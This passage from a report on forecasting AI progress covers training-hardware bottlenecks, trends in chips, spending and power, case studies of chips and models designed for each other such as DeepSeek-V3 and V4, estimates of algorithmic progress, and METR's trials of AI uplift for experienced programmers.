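Pipeline parallelism wastes time in a different way, because chips holding later layers can't start until those holding earlier layers finish. If eight groups of chips pass a whole batch from one to the next, only one group works at a time and each is idle for seven-eighths of the step. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces lets the groups work on different pieces at once and reduces the idle time to 7/39 of the step, or 18%. But smaller pieces make each chip fetch its parameters from memory more often, which can slow it down. A newer schedule removes almost all of the idle time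 by delaying some gradient calculations until a chip would otherwise be waiting.

An H100 chip working with 8-bit numbers can do about 300 multiplications, each with an addition, in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. It avoids waiting for data only if it uses each number it fetches many times. That happens when it multiplies large tables of numbers, at least about 900 rows by 900 columns. Splitting a model across more chips makes the tables on each chip smaller.

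Memory speed matters most when a model writes text. To produce one token, a chip holding the 20 GB model has to read all of it. This takes an A100 about 13 milliseconds and an H100 about 6, while the arithmetic would take the H100 only 0.02. The H100 is therefore only 2.2 times as fast at this task, although it does arithmetic 3.2 times as fast. Operators get more from the chip by having it write hundreds of answers at once, so that each parameter it reads is used for all of them. The bottleneck still slows research on reasoning models, because developers train them by having them write very long solutions. Sharma (2026) notes in *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* that the industry calls this problem the memory wall.

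Chip makers have responded by joining more chips with fast links. The computers that trained GPT-4 had fast links only within groups of eight A100s. The GB200 NVL72, which NVIDIA (2026) sells as one system, joins 72 chips with links that carry 1.8 TB/s per chip, or 130 TB/s in total. Together the chips have up to 13.5 TB of fast memory. Data that once had to cross the slow network between groups of eight chips can now stay on fast links within a group of 72.

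Forecasters who count only FLOP/s miss improvements in memory and links. Epoch AI has built an index for AI agents, which read and write a lot of text, that also includes these improvements. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

### Why adding chips stops helping

A company that can't get faster chips can buy more of the kind it already has, but some work doesn't get faster when more chips share it. Suppose one hour of the 22-hour run on A100s goes to loading data, saving the model and testing it, and extra chips don't shorten that hour. Ten times as many chips would cut the run to 3.1 hours, which is about seven times as fast. A hundred times as many would cut it to 1.2 hours, which is only about 18 times as fast.

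The training steps also have to happen in order, because each one starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. Developers can keep more chips busy by giving each step a larger batch, but this has diminishing returns. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the best direction, and beyond some point the direction is already clear. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from earlier research:

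progress per step = greatest possible progress / (1 + B / b)

Here b is the batch size and B depends on how noisy the gradients are. When b is a tenth of B, doubling the batch gives 83% more progress per step, almost matching the 100% increase in compute. When b equals B, doubling it gives only 33% more. B rises as the model improves, so developers can use larger batches later in a run.

Even the shortest message between chips also takes a minimum time, and a model with many layers needs many messages in sequence. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these limits in 2024 and calculated that a three-month run would start to waste much of its hardware above about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. They estimated that the best available links could raise this threshold to 10<sup>30</sup>, and that no three-month run could pass roughly 10<sup>31</sup>. If runs kept growing at the 2024 rate, developers would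 reach the lowest limit in about three years and the highest in about seven.

These limits come from a theoretical model that is optimistic in several ways, so real runs may hit problems earlier. The limits also assume that batch sizes and model shapes follow familiar patterns. Larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, would allow much bigger runs. The limits are best read as a list of problems that engineers would have to solve, with approximate dates.

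Failures also become more frequent as the number of chips grows. If a chip breaks down once every five years on average, a group of 1,000 has a failure about every 44 hours, and a group of 100,000 has one about every 26 minutes. One failure can stop the whole run, because the other chips need its results. Engineers then restart from the last saved copy of the model and lose any work done since, so on very large runs they have to save often and keep spare machines ready.

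### How fast the hardware has grown

Forecasters often use hardware trends as inputs to larger models of AI progress, so errors in the trends carry over into the forecast dates. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. The six rows for leading supercomputers in the next table come from that work, and the others come from Epoch AI.

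| Quantity | Growth per year | 90% interval | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× | 2019–2025 |
| Number of chips in them | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8× | 2019–2025 |
| Speed of each chip in them | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× | 2019–2025 |
| Cost of their hardware | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1× | 2019–2025 |
| Power they need | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2× | 2019–2025 |
| Speed per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43× | 2019–2025 |
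| Speed per dollar, all AI chips sold | 1.49× | 1.36–1.66× | 2023–2025 |
| Total speed of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | not given | since 2024 |
| Compute to train leading language models | 5× | not given | since 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | not given | recent years |

The narrow intervals for supercomputers make the trends look more certain than they are. Colossus, the fastest in March 2025, was a little over 50 times as fast as Summit, the fastest in January 2019. That is growth of about 1.9 times a year, compared with 2.5 in the trend. The gap arises because Summit, a US government machine for scientific research, was far ahead of most others in 2019. Pilz and colleagues also found several very large machines from 2017 and 2018 that don't fit the later trend, and they estimate that their data covers only 10% to 20% of existing capacity.

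We can test the trends by extending them from March 2025, when Colossus had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the largest computer in November 2026 would equal about 920,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million, about six months ahead of the trend. Power should have reached about 950 megawatts, and Epoch AI describes the largest sites as approaching a gigawatt, so the power forecast was very accurate. Some of the error in the speed forecast may come from converting different chips into H100-equivalents, because the conversion depends on the precision of the arithmetic.

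The size of the largest sites is fairly easy to predict a year or two ahead because each takes about two years to build and is hard to hide. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Sites that will open in 2030 mostly can't be observed yet, so predictions for that year rely on past trends. Pilz and colleagues extend their trends to 2030 and project a computer with two million chips that costs $200 billion and needs 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce.

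### Steady chips, unsteady spending

Epoch AI calculates that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more speed each year from 2023 to 2025. NVIDIA's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as fast. It therefore provides 37 times as much speed per dollar, which also works out to an increase of 49% a year over those nine years.

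But the gains come in bursts. Value for money improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the B200. Extrapolating from either period alone would have given a badly wrong forecast for the other.

Memory speed has been harder to predict. Epoch AI's older analysis *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that memory speed doubled about every four years across 47 chips. Extending that rate from the H100 gives 6.7 TB/s in 2026, but the B200 reached 8 TB/s in 2024. From the A100 to the B200, memory speed doubled about every 20 months. Epoch AI's trend included many ordinary chips, and the makers of the best AI chips had a new reason to pay for faster memory. Epoch AI gave no growth rate for link speed, which NVIDIA raised by half with the H100 and then doubled with the B200.

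NVIDIA has also moved from a new chip generation about every two years to one every year, with Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Rubin in 2026. But a yearly generation can be a smaller step. According to NVIDIA, Blackwell Ultra has the same memory speed (8 TB/s) and link speed (1.8 TB/s) as the B200. It has more memory and is about two-thirds faster at 4-bit arithmetic, which helps mainly with running finished models. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300, which uses Blackwell Ultra, offers about a third more speed per dollar than its predecessor, the GB200. Forecasters who assume that yearly releases have doubled the pace of improvement will therefore overestimate it. Buyers still switch to new chips quickly. Spending on H100s and the closely related H200s fell from $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

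Spending growth has varied even more than the pace of chip improvement. Spending roughly tripled from about $39 billion in 2023 to $120 billion in 2024, then grew by 63% to $196 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, adjusted for inflation. The total speed of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. A forecaster who expected the 2023 rate to continue for two more years would have predicted 36-fold growth, when the actual growth was about sixfold.

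This difference has a fairly clear cause. Chip designers work within physical limits and plan products years ahead, while spending depends on what a few companies expect to earn and how much investors will lend them. Spending also can't grow faster than the economy for long. Colossus cost $7 billion, and if that cost grew by a factor of 1.9 each year, a single computer would cost about $4 trillion in ten years.

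### Shortages of memory and electricity

A trend can also fail because of a supply shortage. Mint's *The global memory-chip shortage will cost us all* reports that during 2025, analysts expected electricity to be the main obstacle to new AI computers and barely considered a shortage of memory chips. Memory prices then rose 50% in the last quarter of the year. Three companies make more than 90% of the world's supply, and one of them, Samsung, had slowed work on a new factory about two years earlier because demand was weak.

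AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking 12 to 16 layers of memory. Sharma reports that producing one bit of this memory uses the manufacturing capacity for about three bits of ordinary memory. Each AI chip therefore takes a lot of memory away from laptops, phones and cars, and AI companies have been willing to pay more than other buyers.

TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that by the third quarter of 2026, worldwide revenue from working memory had risen 369% in a year to nearly $200 billion, while shipments had risen only about 4%. The average price therefore rose about 4.5-fold. An analyst told Mint that new factories won't make a meaningful difference until 2028. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, says manufacturers could later have too much capacity, in which case prices could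 fall just as sharply.

The shortage has not stopped the growth of AI computing so far. In late October 2026, Epoch AI still found that new capacity was doubling every nine months, and shipments of Google's AI chips, measured by total speed, had doubled in a single quarter. The shortage's effect on value for money is less clear, because Epoch AI's price data stop at the end of 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices. Extending the 49% trend into 2026 is therefore risky.

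Electricity is also in short supply. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* argues that the United States can produce enough power but can't connect new data centres and power plants to the grid fast enough. Grid operators have to study how each one would affect the network, and the median wait for a power plant rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, also reports that connections and transmission lines can take years.

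Other evidence suggests that generation is also a problem, at least in some regions. PJM, which runs the grid in the mid-Atlantic states, has promised to supply data centres needing 78 gigawatts but has only 36 gigawatts of dependable new generation on the way, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in ITPro's *Data center industry faces ticking power time bomb*. The consultancy expects the United States to need 16.4 gigawatts of new gas plants a year until 2035, four times the recent rate. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, puts annual growth at 19% for data centres' power demand and 2% for the grid.

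Technology companies are responding by building their own gas plants. Wood Mackenzie warns that only the richest and most experienced can do this. An AI computer's demand for power can change almost instantly, which can damage engines and turbines. The batteries that smooth these changes wear out quickly. Still, the companies that train the largest models are among the richest in the world, so a power shortage may hold back smaller developers first.

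Forecasters could miss the start of such a slowdown. Epoch AI counts chips when companies sell them, so its sales figures could keep rising while new chips sat in storage for lack of electricity.

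## Case studies of chips and models designed for each other

How much a developer gains from faster chips and links depends on the model as well as the hardware. Co-design means shaping chips, networks and models to suit one another. But some of the largest gains came when a method happened to suit chips that companies had built for another purpose.

### From gaming processors to tensor chips

AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, is the best-known accidental match between a model and a chip. Designers had built graphics processors to calculate the colours of many pixels at once by doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers in parallel, and neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on 1.2 million photographs in five to six days, using two gaming cards. Its 60 million parameters made it too big to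 train on one card, so they put half the network on each and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers.

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, so anyone extending the trend would have expected about 23%. The network's basic design dated from the 1980s. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls AlexNet the tipping point after which deep learning benefited from the growth of graphics processors.

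Google then built a chip specifically for neural networks. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the first version, which Google had used since 2015 to run trained networks. It has a grid of 65,536 small units that multiply 8-bit numbers and pass results to their neighbours, so the chip uses each number many times after fetching it from memory. On Google's own workload, it was about 15 to 30 times as fast as the ordinary processors and graphics processors of the time. That workload included many recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, and the most common kind was the LSTM.

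The transformer, the design behind today's language models, removed this word-by-word reading. A recurrent network has to process word 99 before it can start on word 100. During training, a transformer compares all the words in a passage at once by multiplying large tables of numbers, which is what parallel chips do best. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) reported that a Google transformer scored 27.3 on an English-to-German translation test after about 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP of training. Google's earlier recurrent system had scored 24.6 with seven times as much compute. Google trained the transformer on eight NVIDIA graphics processors, so the design suited parallel hardware in general, not just Google's own chip.

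### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. For decades, neural networks looked like a failure on ordinary processors. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues trained a network of the same size on three machines with graphics processors.

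Hooker expects specialised chips to make it increasingly expensive to try unusual ideas. *Beyond Moore's Law* gives the example of text diffusion, which produces a whole passage by gradually refining it. If every new chip suits transformers, this method may never get a fair test. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence hardware by writing software for planned chips before they are widely available, which creates a market for them.

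Hooker's argument is hard to test, since a good method without suitable hardware and a bad method both produce poor results. But it gives forecasters a good reason not to treat today's ranking of methods as permanent, because a new chip can make an old method competitive without anyone having a new idea.

### DeepSeek-V3

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how DeepSeek deliberately designed its model around 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips. The H800 resembles the H100, but NVIDIA had cut the speed of its links to nearby chips from 900 to 400 GB/s to comply with export rules.

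DeepSeek did most of the large multiplications with 8-bit numbers. These take half the memory of 16-bit numbers, and the chip can multiply them twice as fast. But eight bits can represent only 256 values, so if one number in a group is very large, a scale wide enough to include it may round the small ones to zero. DeepSeek therefore gave each small block of numbers its own scale. The chip also lost precision when adding up many products, so the engineers had to move partial sums to other, more precise units, which took some time. In tests on two smaller models, the 8-bit versions were less accurate than the 16-bit ones by under 0.25%.

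DeepSeek also changed how the model chooses which experts process each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Each token goes to one shared expert and to eight of 256 others, which DeepSeek spread over eight machines. Links within a machine were about four times as fast as the network between machines. If a token's eight experts were all on different machines, the network would have to carry the token eight times. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines, so the network carries it at most four times and the faster internal links pass it to the experts on each machine. This means a token can't always go to the eight experts that suit it best.

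The third change runs the remaining communication at the same time as calculation. DeepSeek splits a batch in two, and the chips calculate with one half while they send and receive data for the other. This worked, but moving the data still occupied up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 chip.

With these methods, the 2,048 chips processed about 273 billion tokens a day. At that rate, V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would take 54 days. Each token needed about 250 billion FLOP, a tenth of what Meta's Llama 3.1 needed, although Llama has fewer parameters in total. The chips achieved 43.7% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, close to the 40% that forecasters often assume. But much of the work used 8-bit numbers, and the chips' speed was only about 22% of their 8-bit peak. A forecaster who assumed 40% of the 8-bit peak would have expected the training to take about half as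 long.

DeepSeek also had to abandon an idea that didn't suit its chips. Its engineers invented a number format more accurate than the standard 8-bit ones, but converting numbers into and out of it could add 50% to 100% to the time spent on communication. This is a small, well-documented case of Hooker's hardware lottery. Zhao and colleagues ask chip makers to build the conversion into future hardware.

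They also calculated how fast such a model could write on better hardware. Suppose each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token is a list of about 7,000 numbers, which travels to nine experts at one byte per number and returns at two:

3 bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers ≈ 6 million bytes

Over a network carrying 50 GB/s, this takes 121 microseconds. Processing two half-batches in turn doubles that time, and V3 has 61 layers, so each new token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, which allows at most 67 tokens a second. With the 900 GB/s links of NVIDIA's 72-chip GB200 rack, the same calculation gives about 1,200. Nobody had tested this figure, and it ignores most other delays, but it shows why faster links alone could matter so much for reasoning models, which produce very long answers.

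### Models and racks of 2026

DeepSeek's next generation dropped the four-machine rule. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dividing the work so that the chips process the experts in small waves. While the chips calculate one wave, they receive tokens for the next and send back results from the previous one. On NVIDIA and Huawei chips, this ran finished models 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong existing software, and up to 1.96 times as fast when delays matter most. The gain came from software alone, so nobody could have predicted it from a list of new chips.

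*DeepSeek-V4* also gives a rule for how much link speed is enough. The larger V4 model does 6,144 FLOP of calculation for every byte sent to or from an expert, so each GB/s of link speed supports about 6.1 trillion FLOP/s. The 900 GB/s that a B200 can send in each direction supports about 5,500 trillion FLOP/s, more than the chip's 8-bit peak of 4,500 trillion. Faster links inside the rack would therefore help this model little, while a 50 GB/s network would support only about 300 trillion FLOP/s.

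V4 stores its experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers. This saves memory but doesn't raise the peak speed of current chips, which multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than two 8-bit ones. DeepSeek says future chips could in theory do the mixed multiplication a third more efficiently. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports that older AMD chips without 4-bit units have to unpack the numbers before using them, which takes extra time.

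American companies also design models for particular racks. Neowin's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes OpenAI as saying the model was "co-designed for, trained with, and served on" NVIDIA's GB200 rack. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) says the model is 25% faster than its predecessor, but that figure doesn't separate the rack's effect from the model's.

NVIDIA claims a larger gain for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, saying it runs ten times as fast on the GB200 rack as on the older H200 system. The newer chip's 16-bit arithmetic is less than three times as fast, so most of the claimed gain must come from other sources, such as the links between chips, memory, lower precision and software. NVIDIA sells the rack and chose the comparison, so the tenfold figure is best treated as a favourable case.

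Chip makers now plan for mixture-of-experts and reasoning models from the start. Google engineers Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) say in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that the move to these models requires hardware that does more than add FLOP/s. Google says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that it designed both of this generation's chips with Google DeepMind. The training chip is about 2.8 times as powerful as the previous generation, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. NVIDIA says it designed the chips, network, power supply and cooling of its Rubin platform as one system.

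### AI that works on its own hardware

In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in Nature. They trained a neural network to place blocks of memory on a chip one at a time, rewarding it for short wires and little crowding. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those that took human experts months.

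Other chip-design researchers doubted this. In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues in San Diego rebuilt the method and found that it generally did worse than a commercial program and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique of trying random changes and keeping mostly the good ones. Google's researchers answered that the San Diego team had skipped a central part of the method, training on earlier chips, and had used far less compute. Igor Markov, another critic, argued in 2024 that the original comparisons were too weak to support the claim. Nature investigated and let the paper stand, with an addendum.

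Google says it has used the method in three generations of its chips, and that in the latest generation the method shortened the wires by 6.2% compared with human layouts. This is fairly good evidence that the layouts work, but it doesn't show that the method beats the best alternatives. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Google's designs are private. Even by Google's figures, the chip itself improves only modestly, and the design time saved may matter more.

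AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has had less criticism. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Google reported that one program found this way recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity by assigning jobs to machines better. Another change made an important piece of low-level code 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Code that runs 23% faster takes 19% less time, so this code must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

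AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit in a planned Google chip. So a model trained on Google's chips improved both the code that trains its successors and a chip they may run on. The reported savings are small so far, and the figures are Google's own. In February 2026, OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", and Neowin reports that early versions helped improve the training and support the deployment of later ones. This account doesn't include how much time the model saved.

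### Gains that don't simply multiply

Forecasting AI progress by multiplying separate trends works only when the gains are independent, and in co-design they often aren't. If they are independent, chips that are twice as fast and methods that need half the compute together give developers four times as much for the same money.

Suppose chips spend 60% of each step calculating and 40% waiting for data. Software that eliminates the waiting by letting them calculate while data arrives would make the step 1.67 times as fast. Links eight times as fast would cut the waiting to 5% of the original step time, making the step 1.54 times as fast. A developer who adopts both still gets only a 1.67-fold gain, rather than the 2.6-fold gain found by multiplying the two, because both remove the same delay.

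Combined gains can also be larger than the product of the separate gains. A chip that handles 4-bit numbers faster speeds up a model only if the model uses 4-bit numbers, and switching a model from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers raises its peak speed only if the chip has this feature. Testing either change alone would show no gain in peak speed, so a forecast based on separate tests would miss the combined speed-up.

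Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how a set of improvements to language models combine. If their separate gains had multiplied, the improvements would have cut training compute by a factor of 21.7, but together they cut it by a factor of only 7.9.

It is equally hard to say whether progress came from hardware or methods. Analysts usually measure hardware progress by the increase in FLOP/s and algorithmic progress by the fall in the FLOP needed to reach a given ability, but some of the most useful changes don't fit neatly into either category.

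| Change | What it relies on | Where the usual count puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Training with 8-bit numbers | Chips with 8-bit units, and a method that keeps the model accurate | Hardware, because the number of operations stays the same |
| Splitting a model into experts | Fast links to carry tokens between chips | Algorithms, because each token needs fewer operations |
| FlashAttention, which fetches data from memory less often | The layout of the chip's memory | Neither, because the FLOP count and peak speed hardly change |

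A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* makes a more basic objection. Without cheaper computing, they argue, researchers would not have run the trial-and-error experiments that led to most new algorithms. If so, some of the progress that analysts credit to clever ideas is a delayed effect of better hardware. The AlexNet story supports this, though nobody can measure how much of that progress hardware explains.

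### How fast algorithms improve

Many forecasters still need a number for algorithmic progress because they work with effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since some base year. They can't observe this gain directly, so they usually estimate it as the growth that remains after they account for the inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists measure productivity. Any error in the assumed effect of compute therefore ends up in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

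*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted one formula to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. The formula extends the scaling law for loss by letting each parameter and each token count for more every year. The paper found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about 3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used scores combined from many benchmarks and estimated that it fell about 6-fold a year, with a range from 1-fold to 50-fold.

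MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked, from 2023 to 2025, the least compute any model had needed to reach each of several levels of ability. That compute fell 16-fold a year at the median, and 60-fold in an average weighted by the researcher's own judgement. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) instead used experiments, training small models with the published methods and training texts of each year from 2019 to 2025.

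| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | about 3-fold | Published models, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | about 6-fold (1 to 50) | Combined benchmark scores |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Cheapest model at each level of ability, 2023–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 2.1-fold | Small experiments extended to the compute of 2023 |
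| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | Small experiments, 2019–2025 |

A 3-fold yearly gain compounds to about 240-fold over five years and a 16-fold gain to about a million-fold, so a forecast that depends on the yearly gain can hardly be precise.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catching up with an ability that some model already has, which is easier than reaching it first. For example, developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an early case in which this preserved 97% of a model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. MIRI's estimate also includes gains from later stages of training, such as reasoning training, which Ho's leaves out. The MIRI post predicts a gain of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. On the forum version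 of the post, a commenter gives several reasons to think the estimate is too high.

Even when estimates agree, it may be by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress, all 3- to 4-fold a year, and argues that they measure different things.

The measured contribution of algorithms also depends on the performance target. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that a harder target would have made algorithms look much more important, because old methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach it.

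Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods help large models far more than small ones. In their experiments, the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with compute. Extending the trend to a typical large training run of 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Together, all the changes they studied reduced it by a factor of about 3,360, compared with the 22,000 that Ho's team had found for the same period. At small scale, the total reduction was less than 100-fold. If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas came from the transformer, whose benefit grew as developers spent more on compute.

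The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the old method chosen for comparison. A developer that built ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers but invented nothing new would appear to improve its algorithms by 63% a year if they were compared with LSTMs. But its models would always be twice as efficient as transformers without experts, so that comparison would show no improvement.

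The weakness of this work is how far it extrapolates. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, while the conclusions apply to runs about 100,000 times larger. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study and wrote Epoch AI's review, accepts that scale matters but doubts that it explains everything. He thinks better training data also played a large part, and his best guess is now 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

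Patel and Han's results support him on data. By 2025, better text had cut the compute their small models needed by a factor of 12, while better model designs had cut it by a factor of only 3.7. They warn against concluding that work on models mattered less, because they think its main value was in making very large amounts of compute usable. It did this by keeping training stable and working around limits on memory and the links between chips. This work is a form of co-design, and its benefits barely show up in an experiment with small models.

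*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that some improvements work only with one company's combination of models, hardware and surrounding software. Rivals can't easily copy these gains, and outsiders may not learn of them until a new model appears.

### What chip plans can predict

Other forecasters think hardware makes the next few years easier to predict. Chips usually take years to design, and companies announce them long before most customers can use them. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Nesov expects NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra racks, announced for 2027, to come into use mostly in 2029. He uses this to predict when OpenAI will be able to offer much larger models to all its users. A breakthrough in chip design today could hardly change that date, because the chips for 2028 are already well into development.

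This argument works well for the supply of compute and links. It also narrows the range of likely methods, since developers must train their models on existing chips. But lead times aren't always long. Jouppi and colleagues report that Google designed, built and installed its first tensor chip in 15 months.

Chip plans are less useful for predicting when developers will learn to use a new feature. NVIDIA announced the H100, with its 8-bit arithmetic, in March 2022. According to Zhao and colleagues, no large openly available model had used 8-bit training before DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024. A forecaster who read the H100's specifications in 2022 could have known that training might become up to twice as fast, but not that large openly available models would take more than two and a half years to use the feature. In V4, by contrast, the model already has 4-bit experts, and the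 possible gain of a third depends on a chip maker adding support for them.

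## Evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research

AI could shorten the research cycle without any new chips if it did part of the researchers' work, such as writing code, planning experiments and interpreting results. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much faster people work with AI than without it. A large uplift would make past trends a poor guide to future progress, because most come from years when AI gave its developers little help. Uplift is hard to measure, and people who use AI tools are poor judges of it.

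### A randomised trial with experienced programmers

The most careful evidence concerns ordinary programming, which is only part of AI research. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial METR ran with 16 programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long every task would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each task. Because the programmers had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting one job into three.

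The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average. When they were allowed to use AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of early 2025. METR also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| Who estimated, and when | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, before seeing the result | 39% less |
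| 54 machine-learning experts, before seeing the result | 38% less |
| The programmers, before starting | 24% less |
| The programmers, after finishing | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more (interval: 2% to 39% more) |

The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged AI's effect in particular. After months of using it, they believed that AI made tasks take 20% less time, when it made them take 19% more.

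Screen recordings suggest that, with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also had five years' experience with projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and knew many things about them that nobody had written down for an AI to read.

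When they could use AI, the programmers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast the work would take. A manager who counted lines would have seen a large gain, although the work took longer. Some earlier experiments had found that AI did speed programmers up, but on artificial tasks. In one, programmers with AI were 56% faster at writing a very basic web server, a task that appears many times in AI models' training data.

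The trial had only 16 participants, and its confidence interval comes close to zero. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to small, new projects, where AI may help a lot. This limit is important for AI research, because researchers often write short programs for a single experiment and then throw them away.

### Why the follow-up failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the one for the returning programmers runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

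METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task took.

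A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if programmers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three, or about 30% overall. If the programmer leaves those three out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of 5%.

The first trial had some of this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant says he didn't submit tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. A reanalysis of the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speed-ups from 5% to 25% depending on the context, compared with about 6% overall.

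METR thinks AI probably sped these programmers up by early 2026, and that its estimates are more likely too low than too high. Programmers' reluctance to work without AI doesn't prove that it speeds them up, since those in the first trial also liked a tool that was slowing them down. METR is considering running shorter trials with better pay, using fixed tasks, or assigning each person to use AI for either all of their work or none of it.

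### Tests on research tasks

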